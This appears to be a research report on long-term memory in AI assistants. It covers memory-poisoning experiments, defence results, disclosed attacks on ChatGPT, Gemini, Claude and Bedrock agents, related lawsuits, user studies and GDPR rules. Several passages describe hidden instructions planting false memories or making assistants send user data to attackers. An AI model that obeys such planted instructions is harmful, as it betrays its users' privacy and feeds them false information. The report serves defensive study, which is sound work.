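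In all five systems, this attack succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the instruction. With Letta, for example, it succeeded in 26 per cent of first sessions and 46 per cent of later tasks. A security test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the damage. The original, unoptimised attack succeeded more often in the first session, so the delayed effect isn't always larger.

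Agents also wrote the instruction into new memories as they worked. In 37 to 63 per cent of cases where a later session retrieved hostile material from the optimised attack, at least some of it came from these copies. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove the instruction.

More stored history doesn't always make poisoning worse, however. In another test, the researchers filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the agent read the hostile instruction. The attack then affected later tasks less often with every system, at rates between 0 and 5.3 per cent, because the false entry was only one of many that could be placed in the window. Even a low rate per task can add up over a run. With Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

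An attack can last longer if the hostile instruction reaches memory that the software loads in every session, such as Letta's core memory. In runs that mixed several kinds of task and began with an empty memory, the attack still affected about 15 per cent of Letta's tasks more than 30 sessions later, while its effect faded in the other four systems. When Letta's memory already held a long history, the instruction rarely reached the core memory, and no later task was affected.

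A larger store can hold more for an attacker to steal. It can also make any one false entry less likely to surface, but only if the software selects which entries to load. If it loads the entire store, the false entry is always in the context window, however many harmless entries surround it.

### Telling the model not to save

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change what the model reads, without retraining it. The first was a short warning in the system prompt against saving things just because a document said to. The second was a longer version that another model had refined through repeated testing. The third put markers around each document to label it as untrusted, followed by a reminder, and the fourth combined these markers with the short warning. The researchers then let the attack adapt to the defences.

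| Belief and preference memories stored | No defence, original attack | Short warning, adapted attack | Refined instruction, adapted attack | Untrusted markers, adapted attack | Warning and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 93.2% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 90.4% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
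| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 67.4% | 56.4% |

No single defence worked for every model. Even the short warning stopped every attack on Gemini, but it did almost nothing for GPT-5.4. The refined instruction protected GPT-5.4 well, but with Kimi the adapted attack raised the rate from 6 to 65 per cent. A provider would have to test a defence on its own model, and again whenever the model changed.

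The refined instruction allows a model to save something only when the user's own typed words ask for it. The researchers directly asked models under this instruction to remember 70 things, and the models almost always did. But in the donated ChatGPT data, about 95 per cent of memories were saved without such a request, so the instruction would end most automatic memory if strictly applied. The test didn't measure how much users would miss it.

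Scanning documents before the assistant reads them looks promising. The best open model in the study flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the hostile documents and none of the harmless ones. It also usually found where the hostile text began and ended, so the software could remove it and keep the rest. But the test used 20 fixed attack patterns, and an attacker who knew about the scanner might get past it more often.

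Using 1,227 test cases they built for *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that checking each entry before storing it stopped many direct attacks but was unreliable against entries that look harmless when stored. Some of these entries do damage only in combination with another entry, and others only when a particular request arrives. Similarly, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

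### Will stronger models solve the problem?

One argument for generous memory is that models are getting better at resisting manipulation, so restricting memory now would give up real benefits to prevent a shrinking danger. There is good evidence of progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which was already the hardest model to fool in the sleeper study. Anthropic also says its later Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Two LessWrong reviews of developers' safety reports, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* on Anthropic's and *GPT-6 Astra* on OpenAI's, describe further gains in newer models.

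A model that reliably refuses to store false memories does more to limit poisoning than loading fewer memories does. If GPT-5.5 in the example stored 1 per cent of false memories instead of 46.5 per cent, the expected number of affected conversations would fall from 2.1 to about 0.05. Even with every memory loaded, it would be only about 0.1.

But resistance varies with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes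 low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attack came through the chat itself, but higher rates when it came through tools and outside content, which is how sleeper memories get in.

Small failure rates also matter more to a provider than to any one user. If 100 million people each gave an assistant one hostile document a year, and 1 per cent of those documents planted a false memory, the assistant would store a million false memories a year. When an attack aims to extract information instead, a single success can expose everything the assistant can reach.

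Most of this evidence concerns whether a model obeys a hostile instruction when it first reads it. Resisting such an instruction is a different skill from rejecting a stored memory that looks like the user's own. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own memories, it stored only 6.5 per cent of the planted agent actions, but it acted on such memories 60 per cent of the time once they were loaded for a related request. The *MemoryDojo* tests, from November 2026, follow poisoning into later sessions, but they used smaller models, so they can't show how much of this weakness remains in the strongest ones.

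## What has gone wrong in deployed assistants?

Using test accounts, security researchers have repeatedly stolen or altered the memories of commercial assistants and reported the flaws to the providers. Businesses have tried to plant favourable memories in people's assistants, though nobody has measured how often they succeeded. The most serious claims come from families suing OpenAI, who say that ChatGPT's memory contributed to a death. None of these reports identifies a user whom an attacker harmed through an assistant's memory.

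### Early demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024, while OpenAI was still introducing memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed his report, calling the problem a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a fuller demonstration, SpAIware, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. When someone using ChatGPT's Mac app asked about an untrusted page or document, hidden text made ChatGPT save an instruction to send the user's data to an outside server. ChatGPT loaded its saved memories into every new conversation, so from then on the attacker received the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

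The theft also depended on a flaw that let data out, which Rehberger had reported in April 2023. OpenAI added a check in December 2023, but only to the web version, and the Mac and Android apps still had the flaw when they came out in 2024. Without memory, the flaw could have exposed only one conversation.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, the same month Rehberger published his findings. The fix stopped the data from leaving, but a web page could still plant a memory, so an attacker could keep giving the user false information.

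In February 2025 Rehberger described a similar attack on Gemini, whose memory feature was then available only to paying subscribers. Gemini generally did not save memories while processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this with a document containing an instruction that took effect when the user next replied. Gemini treated the instruction as the user's own request and stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. The attack did not extract any data from Gemini's memory. Gemini showed a notice whenever it saved something, so an attentive user could have caught the false entries.

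According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low and had not announced a fix when Rehberger published. He replied that the effect on one person could still be serious, and recommended that Gemini ask users before saving anything. Techzine reports that Google had dealt with his earlier attacks on Gemini by restricting the links that carried data out, without solving the underlying problem. OpenAI had responded to SpAIware in much the same way.

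### Agents and connected apps

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked the memory of a travel chatbot it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making assistants. The chatbot could book trips and read web pages. The team had turned on its memory, so a model wrote a summary at the end of each session for use in later ones.

In the test, the user gave the chatbot a link to a page with invisible instructions. The instructions targeted the model that wrote the session summary, not the one talking to the user, so the chatbot's reply looked normal. The summary then carried the instructions into the system prompt of later sessions. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the chatbot booked it and silently sent the details to an outside server. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, so a planted instruction could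 last that long. Each user had a separate memory, which confined the damage to one person.

Amazon replied that developers could easily prevent this with its Guardrails feature, which the researchers had not turned on. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack and says it found no vulnerability in the platform. The experiment shows what could happen to a developer who turns on memory without the protections, but Unit 42 doesn't report how often the attack worked. Palo Alto Networks and several other companies that publish this kind of research also sell products that defend against such attacks, which is a reason to trust their demonstrations more than their warnings.

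Another security company, Radware, attacked ChatGPT accounts connected to apps such as Gmail and Google Drive. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several attacks, the simplest of which doesn't need memory. The attacker emails hidden instructions to someone who has connected Gmail. When that person asks ChatGPT to do something with their inbox, ChatGPT reads the email, follows the instructions and sends private data out.

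Memory let the attacker keep stealing information after the user had shared a hostile file only once. ChatGPT stored two rules: to find an email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message, and to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. To keep memory and connected apps apart, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connected app, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the app.

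Radware also changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice. Blocking data from leaving would not prevent that. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware gives a success rate of 100 per cent for one version of the attack, but not the number of attempts.

### Browsers and web tools

Some attacks reach an assistant's memory without fooling the model. In October 2025 LayerX, a browser-security company, reported that an attacker could forge a request from a victim's logged-in browser and write hostile instructions into the victim's ChatGPT memory. Because the request uses the victim's login, this step would work even if the model never followed hostile instructions in web pages. ChatGPT would then retrieve the false entry during ordinary use, which LayerX says could give the attacker control of the victim's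 account or browser. LayerX also says that people using OpenAI's browser, Atlas, were more exposed because it had little protection against phishing. The company reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details.

A similar flaw in Claude's Chrome extension exposed past chats. According to BeyondMachines, an attacker could read the user's chat history, get into their Gmail and Google Drive, and send emails in their name. Anthropic fixed the flaw in a version released on 15 January 2026, which accepted commands only from Claude's main web address.

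In October 2025 Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude gather a user's saved conversations and upload them to an attacker's account through the tools that connect it to the internet. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first closed his report as a model safety issue, as OpenAI had done the year before. After he published his findings, Anthropic told him that the flaw did count as a reportable security vulnerability.

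In 2026 Oasis Security described a chain of three flaws that it called Claudy Day. A malicious search result took people to a real Claude chat that already contained invisible instructions. Security Buzz reports in *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data* that the attack could reach conversation history and stored memory even in a basic session, and that the attack was more dangerous if Claude had access to other tools. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw by the time Oasis published and was still working on the other two.

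Willison (2026) reports another case, from July 2026, in which Ayush Paul got Claude to leak personal information through a hole in the design of its page-opening tool. Anthropic lets the tool visit only addresses that the user has typed or that Claude's search tool has returned. This design, which Willison had admired, should prevent hidden text from making Claude write private facts, such as its memories of the user, into a web address and open it.

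Most later reports are warnings. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a threat model that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026. O'Flaherty (2026) quotes a threat-intelligence specialist on the same danger in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* Both explain how an attack could happen, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration on a working product.

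### Businesses that plant recommendations

The best evidence of attempts to manipulate real users' assistants comes from Microsoft's security researchers, who reported in February 2026 on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

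The researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All the companies were genuine businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such a button to a website. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

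These figures are for prompts and companies, and Microsoft doesn't say how many users clicked a link, how many assistants stored the entry, or whether any assistant later recommended a company because of it. It says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases an attack that had once worked no longer did. The post illustrates the danger with made-up stories about a finance chief who signs a multi-million contract and a small firm that goes bankrupt.

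The true number of attempts is probably higher than 50, because a count of links in emails would miss buttons that people can click on websites. Microsoft's published search queries look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they would also miss prompts without such words.

Some of the attempts probably worked. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, several assistants stored much more when pasted text contained a phrase such as "remember". A prefilled link also helps the company because its text arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant told to save only what the user asks for would have little reason to refuse.

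Microsoft says its Copilot filters out known attacks and separates the user's instructions from outside content. It advises people to check their assistant's memories and delete any they don't recognise. However, the audit found that some memory pages show only part of what the assistant has stored.

### Lawsuits that name memory

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company designed its GPT-4o model to foster psychological dependency through features including persistent memory, flattery and a humanlike manner. It says memory was on by default and Adam never changed the setting. ChatGPT allegedly stored his values, beliefs and influences, and used them to write replies that kept him talking.

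The complaint also makes an almost opposite argument, which is that ChatGPT used too little of Adam's past, not too much. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", and OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. The family says any reasonable system would have recognised an emergency from this evidence, but that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to assume innocent intent at each new interaction.

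On the day Adam's family sued OpenAI, the company published a blog post about helping people in distress (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI later denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the two groups that brought the cases, says OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement through persistent memory, displays of empathy and answers that echoed people's emotions. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

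The most specific allegation about a stored memory comes from the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal drug. They sued OpenAI in May 2026, and their complaint lists five design features as harmful, starting with memory (PPC Land, 2026). It alleges that ChatGPT stored a note in June 2024 about Nelson's "severe" substance use disorder. It also alleges that ChatGPT then used information about him to personalise its advice about drugs, when it should have refused to continue or directed him to professional help. Four months before the alleged note, OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unprompted.

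In this complaint, too, the family objects to ChatGPT forgetting as well as remembering. Another of the five features they cite is a short context window. They say ChatGPT's earlier warnings dropped out of the window, leaving the model with recent conversations in which Nelson's drug use seemed normal.

OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family in a statement to CBS News for *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It also said that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to real-world help.

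It is easier to determine from the chat logs what ChatGPT told Nelson and Raine than what memory contributed. GPT-4o readily answered dangerous questions and tended to agree with users, which could have done harm within a single conversation. Isolating the effect of memory would require knowing what ChatGPT would have written without it.

### Would a smaller default have helped?

A provider can make an assistant use less past context by default by leaving memory off until the user turns it on, or by leaving it on but keeping only a short list of notes. The table shows the likely effect of each on someone who never changes the settings.

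| Case | Memory off at first | Short list of notes |
|---|---|---|
| **SpAIware (ChatGPT, 2024)** | Prevents the continuing theft | No difference, since ChatGPT already worked this way |
| **False memories in Gemini (2025)** | Prevents it | No difference, since one false note is enough |
| **Unit 42's travel chatbot (2025)** | No difference, since the researchers turned memory on themselves | Could prevent it, if no model wrote summaries automatically |
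| **ZombieAgent (ChatGPT, 2025)** | Prevents the continuing theft and the false medical history, but not a single theft from email | Little difference |
| **Forged request (ChatGPT, 2025)** | Probably prevents it | No difference |
| **Chrome extension (Claude, fixed 2026)** | Little difference, since old chats and email remain exposed | Little difference |
| **Thefts through web tools (Claude, 2025–26)** | Reduces the loss, if search of past chats is off too | Reduces the loss, on the same condition |
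| **Recommendation links (several assistants, 2026)** | Prevents a lasting effect | No difference |
| **Raine and Nelson lawsuits** | Unclear | Unclear |

Keeping the memory list short does little against planted memories, because an attacker needs only one entry. SpAIware worked partly because ChatGPT loaded its whole list every time. Asking the user to approve each new memory, as Rehberger suggested for Gemini, would do more. It could also stop the recommendation links, provided people read the approval message before they agree. Approval wouldn't help if the attacker could write to the memory directly, as in the forged request.

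A smaller memory limits what an attacker can steal. But if a user has connected their email, the inbox may well hold more private information than the assistant's memory. Radware's simplest attack took data from connected apps without planting anything, so a provider worried about theft would also need to restrict those connections.

Keeping memory off by default looks much better in the table, but it protects only the people who leave it off. Anyone who later turns it on faces the same attacks as before, so the flaws themselves still need fixing.

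The lawsuits are harder to judge. If ChatGPT had stored less about Adam Raine, it might have seemed less like a confidant to him, but it would also have had less evidence that he was in danger. OpenAI's current exception for safety uses could keep such evidence available even when personalisation is off. A careful adviser would want to know about Nelson's history of drug problems, and the complaint mainly objects to what ChatGPT did with that information. Turning memory off might have made the advice less personal, but it would not have stopped ChatGPT from answering on the day he died, because he was discussing kratom and Xanax in that conversation.

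## What do users expect an assistant to remember?

Many users don't know that their assistant remembers anything from one chat to the next, and people who see what it has stored are often unpleasantly surprised. Users also like not having to repeat themselves. Most of the evidence comes from small interview studies, which show the range of views but not how common each one is. Interviews also record what people say they want, which can differ from what they choose.

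### What people think memory is

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. A substantial group thought that memory ended with the chat. People who believe this may open a new chat to clear the assistant's context when it gets stuck on a bad instruction. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, and worried that private information could become a permanent part of the model. Participants with some technical experience often gave a more accurate description, of a system that summarises what the user says or picks out points worth keeping and stores them separately. Many participants said they didn't know how memory worked, and one AI researcher had never used it.

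Early assistants kept no memory between chats, and some people may not have noticed that this has changed. They might describe a medical problem, close the chat and wrongly assume that the assistant no longer has the information.

Some people make the opposite mistake and expect the assistant to remember too much. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found chat logs in which users referred to earlier conversations that the model couldn't see. One user asked it to redo "the previous programming problem" with the answers in dollars and cents. The model asked for more detail, the user supplied it, and the work continued. People who expect too much memory usually find out quickly because the assistant fails to produce what they ask for, while those who expect too little may not find out until an old fact turns up in an answer, if at all.

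Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues surveyed 150 people, mainly college students, for *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature* when the feature was new. Many had used ChatGPT extensively without knowing that it had a memory. Some knew about the feature in general terms, but most didn't know in detail how to manage it. Awareness has probably risen since, though the feature has also become more complicated.

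*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds about its memory feature. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They saw its memory as more machine-like than a person's, because it seemed detailed, accurate, unemotional and unable to forget. They wanted to see what it held and have more control over it. Twenty interviews can't show what share of all users would react this way, but the surprise is easy to understand, because ChatGPT had saved about 95 per cent of its notes without being asked in the donated data that Dash and colleagues and Zaman and Hoque examined.

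### What people like about being remembered

When Zhang and colleagues interviewed users, the benefits of memory they mentioned most often were more personal and efficient answers. One liked not having to re-enter everything while working on the same large assignment. Another thought an assistant with memory would feel like someone who knows you. Some of these comments described what people hoped memory could do rather than what it had done.

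*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory brings people closer to an assistant. In this randomised trial, 992 people discussed personal relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the control group's received no personal information. Participants rated both personalised models as much more personal, but their sense of closeness and their ratings of the model's usefulness rose at about the same rate in all three groups. People seem to warm to an assistant they use every day whether or not it remembers them. The result fits the four-month diary experiment, in which extra history left satisfaction almost unchanged.

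An average can hide the moments when a memory pleases or annoys someone. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who used AI companions or other virtual characters, and drew their main findings from eight interviews about memory. One woman liked it when her companion asked whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried. Another participant described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a familiar gesture. In both cases the companion drew on a shared past without saying that it remembered.

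Most of the complaints were about accurate memories brought up at the wrong time. A companion asked one user "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days before. Another told a user to avoid cold drinks just after the user had asked for something iced. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's remembered fear of thunder. These users wanted the companion to pay attention to what was happening now, not necessarily to store less.

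Too little memory annoyed them as well. One participant disliked having to supply the same instructions and materials again for an image. The same person had also started a new chat to get away from a personal problem, and objected when the assistant brought it up there. This user treated a new chat as a boundary, which memory across chats can override.

Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write a prompt, Reconsider. It instructs the model to check whether a memory is still valid, whether the user would permit its use, whether it adds anything, whether the time is right, and how much of it to use. The model then ignores the memory, lets it shape the reply silently, mentions it, or asks the user before using it. Two language models judged 400 pairs of replies and preferred the ones written with Reconsider by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The gains were uncertain for the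 GPT and Claude models, and no companion users rated the replies, so the test can't show whether people would prefer them.

People also disagree about how much control they want. One of the disabled users in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) preferred "starting off with a fresh AI every time". Another thought controls over what carries over between sessions would be overwhelming, but still wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms. A third might use an assistant more if it showed which information it would save. A fourth would find more control helpful only if AI were less ableist and could be trusted with the information. Neither a single default nor a long page of settings can suit all four.

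### What people want forgotten

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked people in the United States about times when they had told an assistant something and later wished it would forget. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people and sorted the information into 15 categories:

- **Identity and background:** identifying details, cultural or ethnic background, and religious, political or other beliefs.
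- **Practical affairs:** health, finances, legal or official proceedings, and sensitive career information.
- **Relationships and intimacy:** sex and the body, romantic relationships, family, and tensions with other people.
- **Painful or stigmatised experiences:** emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities.

(The four headings are only for ease of reading, since the study lists the categories without grouping them.)

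Providers don't usually treat several of these as sensitive. Claude's default excludes health, ethnicity, religion and politics, for example, but Xu and colleagues point out that its public documentation doesn't mention emotional vulnerability, negative self-image or conflict with other people. A harmless subject can also include sensitive details. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while employed.

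Many participants had shared the information for a good reason, such as getting advice about a relationship, sexual health or a legal problem. Others had said more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Advising people to share less wouldn't help those who need the assistant to know something now but don't want it to remember that information later.

The survey can't show how common it is to want an assistant to forget something, because Xu and colleagues accepted only people who had already wanted this. For the same reason, they don't use the number of incidents in each category to estimate how often each concern arises.

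### A rule for forgetting

Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a prototype with a standing rule that keeps chosen categories of information out of memory. All 15 categories are selected at setup, and the user can deselect any of them. A language model checks each message for the selected categories. If it finds one, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory, though the assistant can still use the information within that chat. The chat disappears after 24 hours unless the user extends the time, keeps the chat visible or lets it contribute to memory.

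Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary memory controls, using invented scenarios that resembled their own experiences. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember and why, ten trusted it more, and ten rated it more usable. FENCE didn't clearly reduce mental effort, perhaps because people had to think about the categories and exceptions.

Participants' use of the ordinary controls is more revealing than the ratings. When told to imagine that they didn't want the assistant to keep what they had just shared, only three found the memory settings by themselves. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

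It is natural to try asking an assistant to forget something. OpenAI says this works for ChatGPT's saved memories but not for the chats themselves. In the test, one participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, got a confirmation, and then checked by asking for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember it, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

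The study also reports that participants didn't feel that FENCE made the assistant less useful. But each session lasted about an hour, so no one had to explain a situation again a month later. Some participants did see possible drawbacks. One pointed out that a long chat might contain months of unrelated work that the user wanted to keep, and that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past even though the subject matches a protected category.

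Detection is imperfect too. On 1,300 test messages, the small model in FENCE found 82 per cent of the category labels that human reviewers had assigned, but about a third of its labels were ones the reviewers had not assigned. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94 per cent, with about the same share of extra labels. A rule like this would therefore miss some things the user wanted forgotten and exclude others they wanted remembered.

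### Does being remembered make people disclose more?

An assistant with memory keeps what people tell it, and it may store more if being remembered encourages them to share more. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students had ten short daily conversations with a voice assistant that referred to earlier sessions. After each conversation, they rated the assistant's memory and how comfortable they felt discussing personal and wide-ranging subjects.

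Students' comfort rose by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. When a student rated the assistant's memory one point higher, their comfort in the next session was about 0.17 points higher, after allowing for how comfortable they already were. One student gave up on building a relationship after the assistant forgot their cat's name, and treated the sessions as speaking practice instead.

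This is weak evidence that memory causes disclosure. Every student used the same assistant with memory, so there was no comparison group. The memory rating also combined "remembers past conversations" with "understands me", and students who had enjoyed one session tended to rate the assistant's memory higher in the next. A student who liked the assistant might rate everything highly. The study also measured how comfortable students felt, not how much they revealed.

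The trial by Akbulut and colleagues compared a memory-based model with a control group, using both participants' own reports and a count of disclosures in their messages. Participants with the memory-based model did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group. But their disclosures rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 without memory. Averaged over the five days, the count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference of about 10 per cent that narrowly missed statistical significance.

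People may therefore disclose slightly more without noticing. However, the researchers had not planned the count as a main test, and they did not correct the result for its growth rate for multiple comparisons. The memory-based model also had instructions for personalising its replies, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, suggest how this could happen. They used a language model to play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from American census data, such as income, marital status and disability. Each simulated user had 80 sessions with an assistant that either could or could not consult its memory. They recorded the sessions in both cases and tested how many attributes a model could infer from the record, so that they could measure memory's effect on what users say separately from how much the assistant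 stores.

By the later sessions, the record contained more information about users whose assistant consulted its memory than about other users, and the gap generally grew. Early on it sometimes contained less, because users whose assistant consulted its memory had less to repeat and wrote fewer words. Memory can therefore reduce disclosure at first, then increase it as the assistant builds on what it has stored.

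The difference appeared only after the assistant had replied. Users revealed the exact value of an attribute in about 21 per cent of their opening messages, with or without memory. They did so in 18.5 per cent of later messages with memory and 12.1 per cent without it. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds another detail, which then goes into the record.

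Simulated users could not easily keep personal attributes private. Correcting a wrong assumption revealed the right answer, and refusing to discuss a subject could also be a clue. For instance, users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than users who had it. When the researchers told the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes, the record revealed about as much as it did when the assistant had no memory, and the answers kept most of their improvement.

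Real people may react differently from simulated ones, but a small pilot had similar results. Eight people used an assistant with memory alternately on and off, and were told not to state their attributes. For all eight, the model inferred more new attributes while memory was on.

Together, the studies make a small increase in disclosure plausible, especially when an assistant keeps mentioning what it has stored. If the increase is around 10 per cent, it affects how much is stored much less than automatic saving does.

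### Why the starting setting matters

People often keep a setting that somebody else has chosen for them. In the best-known example, most employees whose employer automatically enrols them in a pension stay enrolled. Some people keep a default because they agree with it, but others don't want the bother of changing it, take it as a recommendation or never notice it. Not noticing may be especially important for memory, since someone who thinks an assistant forgets everything after each chat has no reason to look for a memory setting.

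No provider or outside researcher seems to have published what share of users turn memory off. When ChatGPT began referring to all past chats by default in April 2025, VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations* described fears that the platform was "listening" to its users, but those fears don't show how many people changed the setting.

A low opt-out rate wouldn't show that users want memory, because users who don't know about it also leave it on. A provider could learn more by randomly starting new accounts with memory on or off. If 90 per cent of people in each group kept the setting they started with, the default would be determining the setting for most of them. If most people in both groups ended up with memory on, that would be much better evidence that they wanted it.

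The FENCE test gives limited evidence of what people do when they see the choice. Four of the 15 participants kept all the preselected categories, and the other 11 removed at least one. Xu and colleagues take the four as a sign of how much people may want to exclude from memory, but some of them may just have accepted the default. Far more people adjusted a default that appeared during setup than found the ordinary memory settings on their own. The participants were in a study about memory, though, and ordinary users in a hurry might click straight through.

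Inertia is also a problem when memory is off by default. People who would like an assistant to remember their diet or current project may never discover that it can, and will keep repeating themselves.

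## What do data-minimisation rules require of the default?

No court or regulator seems to have ruled on whether an assistant may have memory on by default. The general data-protection rules still apply, because a stored note such as "User is vegetarian" is personal data. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that a provider typically keeps memory in searchable storage that may look much like a conventional customer database. Such storage carries the usual duties of access, correction, deletion and security.

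Data-minimisation rules set no maximum amount of memory. A provider has to state a purpose and limit itself to the data that purpose requires, so most of the argument is about how broadly it may describe the purpose. As the law stands, a provider would struggle to justify storing health information by default or loading a user's whole profile for every question, but it could much more easily defend a short list of ordinary notes.

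### The rules in force

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the European Union, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the provider.

Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. The word "adequate" gives a little support to using more context by default, since an assistant with half of someone's medication list could give worse advice than one with all of it.

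Article 25 of the GDPR, *Data protection by design and by default*, is binding. Its second paragraph requires a controller to ensure that "by default, only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose" are processed. This applies to how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it stores them and how accessible they are. In its 2020 guidance, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, expects a controller to choose settings under which only strictly necessary processing happens unless the user changes something. Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR* reports a similar reading in guidance from the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large technology companies.

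Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveal health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is explicit consent. A setting that is on by default can't provide it, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not consent. Someone who types in a diagnosis to get advice may well be agreeing to its use in that answer, but keeping the diagnosis for years serves a different purpose.

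The court also interprets Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the ban can cover data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, so a note that someone orders halal food might count as information about religion. In a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook, it ruled that if a company collects data as a single block and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole block under the ban unless an exception applies. A memory summary that mentions the user's asthma and their spreadsheet software in the same paragraph looks rather like such a block, though no court has considered one.

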